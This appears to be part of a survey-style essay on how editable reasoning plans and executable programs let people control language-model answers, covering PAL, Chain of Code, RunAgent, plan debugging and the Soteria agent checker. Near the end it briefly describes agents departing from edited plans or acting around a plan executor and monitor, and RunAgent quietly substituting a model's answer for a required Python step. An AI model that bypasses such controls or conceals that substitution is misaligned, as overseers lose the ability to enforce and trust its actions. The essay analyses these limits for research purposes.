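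Their approach suggests deleting the old response after editing a pseudocode plan, then generating a new one. If someone changes `cheapest` to `fastest` but leaves the old response in the conversation, answer C and the argument for it remain in the model's input and can influence the new answer.

*Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) draws the reasoning as a graph. Users can flag a step, delete it and everything that follows, or add their own step for the model to continue from. Accuracy on school maths was 92% with this tool, compared with 75% when people could only read the reasoning. But these scores are for a person and a model working together, and a person who can spot a mistake in school maths can often work out the answer too.

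In the paper's main example, the model correctly counts 98 animal legs on a farm, then mistakenly adds two for the farmer. The user deletes that step, which leaves the correct answer, 98. The model writes nothing after the deletion, so the example doesn't test whether it follows edits. The study had only 24 participants, and its reference list gives the wrong authors for Lanham and colleagues' paper, which lowers confidence in the rest of the work.

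People may also make few edits even when they can. In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 16 people use two editable versions of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, one in plain text and one arranged as a tree. The tree version also paused to ask for information, such as the user's budget for a trip. Participants rated their sense of control at 5.75 out of 7 with the tree and 4.19 with plain text. But they rarely changed anything unless the system asked them a question. One participant said of the plain-text version, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start."

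The users were considering personal dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend, so there was no correct answer to show whether the model had followed their edits. Their ratings show they felt in control, but they could have felt that way even if the model ignored some of what they wrote. They were not significantly more satisfied with the final responses.

A system could ask similar questions about a pseudocode plan. An undefined function such as `is_relevant` is an obvious place to ask what the user means. *Co-CoT* (2025) proposes a simple conversational method in which the model lists numbered steps, asks whether the user wants to change any, and rewrites the affected steps before giving its final answer. Because the model asks before it answers, the user's edit doesn't have to compete with an answer already on the page.

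### The same edit in prose and pseudocode

No published study appears to have made the same edit in a prose plan and a pseudocode plan and then compared the answers. Liu and colleagues edited prose plans for programming agents by adding, removing and reordering steps, and found that a poor plan could be worse than none. This shows that the plans influenced the agents, but not whether the agents did what each edited plan called for, because a plan for fixing a bug doesn't imply one particular patch.

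Cao and colleagues' training plans come in both prose and pseudocode, so some of the materials for a direct comparison already exist. A researcher would first have to remove the extra information from the pseudocode versions. For a task like the courier problem, they could then change "choose the cheapest" to "choose the fastest" in the prose and `cheapest` to `fastest` in the pseudocode, and compare how often the model's answer matched each edit.

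The test should also include questions that don't mention price, so that the edited plan doesn't contradict the user's request. Otherwise, if the model ignored an edit, the researcher couldn't tell whether it had misunderstood the notation or deliberately followed the user's original request instead.

The researcher would need to run this test on current models, with reasoning switched on. Somov and colleagues used open models because most commercial systems don't let researchers place an edited structure in the model's own output. Users of those systems would normally send the edited plan back as a new message. A model may give more weight to a change the user asks for than to an unexplained change in text it appears to have written.

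## Does running the plan as a program give firmer control?

Running a plan as a program makes edits to the calculation reliable, because an interpreter can't fall back on the original question. In Wen and colleagues' notation, a model draws on both the question X and the plan Z when it writes a response. An interpreter receives only Z:

Y = run(Z)

If someone edits Z, the interpreter computes the answer from the edited version, regardless of the question. Somov and colleagues relied on this when they used software to add up the marks in an edited rubric. But a model still writes the program, and often the reply too, and this guarantee doesn't cover either of those steps.

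### One program before and after an edit

An early version of this design comes from Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, which stands for program-aided language models. They showed a model a few problems with matching programs, had it write a program for a new problem, and took Python's output as the answer. In one example, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels for $3 each, and the question is how much money she has left. Shortened, the program is:

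```
cash = 23
price = 3
spent = 5 * price
remaining = cash - spent
```

Suppose a person changes the second line to `price = 4`. Python's values are then:

| Variable | Original program | Edited program |
|---|---|---|
| `price` | 3 | 4 |
| `spent` | 15 | 20 |
| `remaining` | 8 | 3 |

The question still gives the price as $3, but Python runs only the code, so it returns 3 every time. A model given both the edited code and the question might go back to its original answer of 8. Many models went back to their original answers when Somov and colleagues edited their code traces.

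The guarantee applies only to the code that Python runs. Some of Gao and colleagues' programs include reasoning in ordinary language, written as comments, which Python ignores. If the program had the comment "she buys five bagels" and someone changed "five" to "six" without changing the code, the answer would still be 8. Someone who doesn't program could easily make this mistake, because the comment is the part they can read.

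Variable names don't change what a program computes either, but they help the model write it. On maths problems, Gao and colleagues' method scored 71.8% with meaningful names and 59.0% with names such as `a` and `b`. Adding comments to the single-letter version raised its score to 69.0%. A name can also mislead a reader. For example, Python runs `cheapest = max(prices)` without an error and stores the highest price in `cheapest`.

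### From a single run to tool use

Gao and colleagues mainly wanted to improve accuracy. They made a school maths benchmark harder by replacing one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, solved 23% of these questions with a chain-of-thought and 61% when Python did the calculation. The researchers compared 25 pairs of chain-of-thought answers to the easy and hard versions. In 16 pairs, the reasoning was nearly identical, which suggests that the model usually used the right method but got the arithmetic wrong.

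In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lyu and colleagues aimed for faithfulness. A model translates the question into a mix of ordinary-language sub-questions and code, and a solver computes the answer from the code. The solver always gives the same result for the same code, so the code accurately shows how the solver reached the answer. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the translation itself remains unexplained.

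Current models usually use an interpreter as a tool. The model writes some code, a computer runs it, and the output goes into the model's context before the model writes more. Gao and colleagues mentioned this possibility but ran each program only once, at the end. Feeding the output back lets the model repair a program that fails, but it also means the user sees the model's answer instead of the program's output. If a person changes the price of a bagel in the program and the program prints 3, the model may see in the question that a bagel costs $3 and still report the original answer, 8. A developer who needs edits to take effect can avoid this by showing the user the program's output directly.

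### The step from question to program

Running a plan as a program ensures that a correction takes effect, but somebody still has to find the mistake. An interpreter runs a mistaken program as reliably as a correct one. For example, CodePlan's faulty formula for the last Friday in February 2008 would return 28 every time until someone corrected it to return 29.

The most important decisions may come before the program runs. One of Gao and colleagues' examples asks how many vegetables there are in a list that also includes a chair, two tables and three fridges. The program works like this:

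```
# leave out the furniture and the fridges
vegetables = {"potatoes": 2, "onions": 2, "cabbage": 1,
              "lettuce": 1, "cauliflower": 1}
total = sum(vegetables.values())
```

Python adds up the numbers and gets 7, but the model has already decided what counts as a vegetable by writing the list. If it left out the potatoes, Python would return 5, with nothing in the program to show why. A reader could spot the omission here by checking the question, but that would be much harder if the list came from a long document.

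The same applies to biased judgements. An interpreter running CodePlan's essay plan would apply its apparently invented scores exactly and classify geothermal energy as "not feasible". A reader could easily follow the calculation but still wouldn't know where the scores came from.

*Logic-LM* (2023), which has a model translate logic problems for a solver, describes the resulting reasoning as faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". This conflates faithfulness to the formulation with faithfulness to the original question. The solver's answer depends on the formulation even when the formulation is wrong, but it can fit the original question only if the formulation is correct.

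*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) measures how often models write formal descriptions of planning problems that a solver can solve but that don't match the task. If a solver can solve 90 out of 100 descriptions and 60 of those match their tasks, the gap is 30 percentage points. In one method the paper tested, a model repaired its descriptions using the solver's error messages. The solver could then handle more of them, but far fewer matched their tasks, because the repairs often fixed syntax or type errors without correcting the meaning. The error messages don't show whether the model has misread the task.

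A program can also contain its answer from the start. For the courier problem, this is a valid program:

```
print("C")
```

A person can change C to D and the output will change, so the program is perfectly controllable under the definition. But the person must already know the right answer, which defeats the purpose of having a plan to correct. An edit is useful when it changes a rule or a fact and the interpreter computes the consequences.

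### What CodePlan's executable version could and couldn't do

Wen and colleagues trained an executable version of CodePlan, which they call CodeReason. They replaced each pseudocode plan and response with a program whose output served as the answer. CodeReason did best of the methods they compared on SVAMP, a set of simple maths word problems. It did worse than a model trained without plans on MATH, which has harder problems, and on the multi-passage questions of MuSiQue. It also did worse than ordinary CodePlan on HotpotQA.

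An interpreter is unlikely to help much on MuSiQue. To answer the question about the founding of New Zealand, a model has to read the passages, connect the film to the country, and find the date. A program can store these facts in variables, but it has almost nothing to calculate. The model does the difficult part while writing the code, without the chance to reason in words first.

The MATH result may underrate execution, because Wen and colleagues' version of the benchmark lacks the most calculation-heavy parts, where an interpreter would probably have helped most. The way the researchers made the training data may also have weakened the programs, because they asked the annotator to convert each finished response into code that could "print the same response". A single `print` statement containing the response would satisfy that instruction, and a model that learned from such examples would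 gain nothing from running its code.

Current models also write far better code than the ones in this comparison, and Tong and colleagues found a large gain from running the code. The limit on scope will last longer, because even a model that programs very well can't turn "write a friendly letter" into a calculation with one correct result.

### Letting a model fill the gaps

Chain of Code, the method in which a model supplies the results of any lines Python can't run, is a compromise. The fruit-counting program from Li and colleagues shows which lines keep the guarantee. The comments here mark who carries out each line:

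```
num_fruits = 0                            # Python
for object in objects:                    # Python
    object_is_fruit = is_fruit(object)    # model
    if object_is_fruit:                   # Python
        num_fruits += objects[object]     # Python
```

The published answer is 7. If a person changes the last line to `num_fruits += 1`, the program counts kinds of fruit instead of pieces, and Python returns 4 (orange, peach, apple and plum), provided the model makes the same judgements as before. If the person changes `is_fruit` to `is_botanical_fruit`, the answer should become 8, because the pepper now counts. But the original question is still in the model's prompt when it simulates a line, so it might keep using the everyday meaning of "fruit".

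It matters how much work a simulated line contains. Another of Li and colleagues' examples has three lines:

```
answer = 0
answer += is_sarcastic("you don't say")
answer += 1
```

Python can't run the second line, so the model has to judge the sarcasm, do the addition and write the new value of `answer`. If someone changes the first line to `answer = 10`, the model must write 11 before Python can add the final 1. If the judgement were on its own line, as in the fruit program, Python would do the addition.

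Chain of Code scored 84% on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 72% for chain-of-thought. When the model simulated the whole program without Python, it scored 57%, or 63% if it wrote down the variables' values as it went. A simpler version tried to run the whole program in Python and, if that failed, handed all of it to the model. This scored 82% with the values written down. The full method's line-by-line execution therefore added only two points of accuracy, but it matters a lot for control, because in the simpler version a single undefined function leaves the model to simulate every line, including those Python could run.

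The advantage over chain-of-thought was smaller, 61% to 55%, when the examples in the prompt came from different tasks. With a second model, a version of Google's PaLM 2, both methods scored 47%. In some of the tasks, every question calls for the same program with different inputs, so examples from the same task had practically given the model the program.

A more recent system, *RunAgent* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026), applies a similar compromise to plans in ordinary language by adding a few keywords, such as IF, GOTO and FORALL, to steps written in prose. Software goes through the steps in order and chooses a model, Python or another tool for each one. A person can require Python by starting a step with "PYTHON:". The researchers included FORALL because they found that models told to do something for every item in a set often do it for only some of them. With the keyword,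 software visits each item in turn.

For the courier problem, a FORALL step would ensure that the system considers all four couriers once they are on its list. But a model still compiles the list and judges whether an IF step's condition is true. The system checks each result against constraints that a model derived from the task at the start. If a step keeps failing, the system accepts an answer from the model so that it can finish the plan. That makes sense if the goal is to complete the task, but someone who wrote "PYTHON:" to make sure of a calculation would want to know that the model had supplied the answer instead.

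### Debugging a plan before turning it into a program

A person or a computer can also check a plan before it is used. *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* automates this check for planning problems such as delivering packages by truck and plane. The goal is a Python program that can solve every problem of a given type. A model first writes a strategy in pseudocode, and the strategy is debugged before it is converted to Python.

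Pseudocode doesn't run, so to test the strategy, a model follows it on six small problems and writes out the actions for each. A validator, which is ordinary software, checks whether those actions are possible and reach the goal. If they fail, the model identifies the part of the strategy responsible and revises it, up to five times. The version that solves the most problems goes on to the next step.

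In one case, the strategy was to drive a package to the airport and load it onto a plane. The validator rejected the loading step because the package was still inside the truck. The model identified the missing step and added "unload the package from the truck". A person could easily have missed the omission when reading the original strategy, since anyone would unload the truck without being told.

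To see whether this debugging helped, the researchers removed it and kept the later debugging of the Python code. They ran each version three times on each of 17 types of problem. The share of test problems solved, in per cent, was:

| Model | Average, with → without | Best run, with → without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60 → 49 | 74 → 57 |
| Qwen3 | 64 → 59 | 82 → 72 |
| Llama 3.3 | 48 → 50 | 66 → 56 |

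Debugging the strategy helped GPT-4o and Qwen3 but made no clear difference to Llama's average. In the best runs, all three models scored higher with debugging, but the researchers picked those runs by their test scores. Two types of problem account for about eight points of GPT-4o's 11-point gain, since its score on each fell from 67% to zero without debugging. The average gain would probably be quite different with another set of problems.

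A correct strategy can also fail the test, because the model may make a mistake while following it, and the researchers state that their programs carry no guarantee. But the method needs only a few test problems and a reliable way to check the results. Someone with a pseudocode plan could test it in a similar way by having a model follow it on a case with a known answer, such as a month whose last Friday they can look up.

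### Holding an agent to a checked plan

When an agent can cancel bookings or spend money, a mistake may be impossible to undo. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, have an agent write its plan in a Python-like language and check it mathematically before the agent uses any tools. In simpler notation, one of their faulty plans looks like this:

```
booking = look_up(reservation)
hours = hours_since(booking.time)
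if hours <= 24:
    cancel(reservation)
else:
    refuse()
```

The airline's policy allows cancellation within 24 hours, but requires the agent to confirm before cancelling that the passenger hasn't flown any part of the trip. Formally, every call to `cancel` must follow a call that checked that no flights on the same reservation had been flown and returned "true". The plan contains no such call, so the checker rejects it and the model has to repair it.

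The checker works out what must be true at each point in the plan and covers every possible path, including ones that a few test cases might miss. It also rejects plans that can get stuck, such as one with a branch for under 24 hours and another for over 24 hours, but none for exactly 24. Another rule requires the refund amount to come from an earlier look-up of the reservation. A plan with an invented refund written into it would fail, so the checker can catch one kind of program that already contains its answer.

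These checks are only as good as the formal rules. In Soteria, a model drafts the rules from the company's policy, and people then compare them with the policy clause by clause, correcting errors and filling gaps. Models make mistakes in the same kind of translation when they turn a question into a program, but here people check the result once and reuse it for every task of that type.

In Soteria, a separate monitor checks each action as the agent works and blocks any that would break a rule. In tests on 207 tasks with four models, Soteria's agents obeyed the rules every time, compared with at most 93% for other methods. The monitor enforces the same rules that the score measures, so a perfect score is close to automatic. Task success is more informative, because an agent could obey every rule by doing nothing. On average, Soteria's success rate was 1.7 times that of the best alternative.

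But an agent can obey the rules without following the plan. By default, it sees the plan as a list of remaining steps and can still choose other actions. Suppose a manager changes `hours <= 24` to `hours <= 12` in the plan but leaves the rules unchanged. If a passenger asks to cancel after 18 hours, the edited plan requires the agent to refuse, but the monitor would let it cancel because the policy allows it. Soteria also has a strict mode, which permits only the steps in the plan whose conditions hold. To enforce the edit, the manager would need to use that mode or change the rules to match.

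Any such control fails if the agent has another way to act. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that learns unfamiliar games by writing a program to predict what each move will do. A plan executor makes the agent's planned moves one at a time and stops as soon as the game differs from the prediction. The agent's instructions tell it to use the executor, but it can also act in the game directly.

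Strict control also suits some tasks better than others. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that checking in advance works only for fully specified workflows, whereas most realistic agents make up their plans as they learn about their surroundings. A developer can list the branches for cancelling a flight because the procedure is known, but an agent looking for the cause of a software bug has to choose its next steps based on what it finds in each file.
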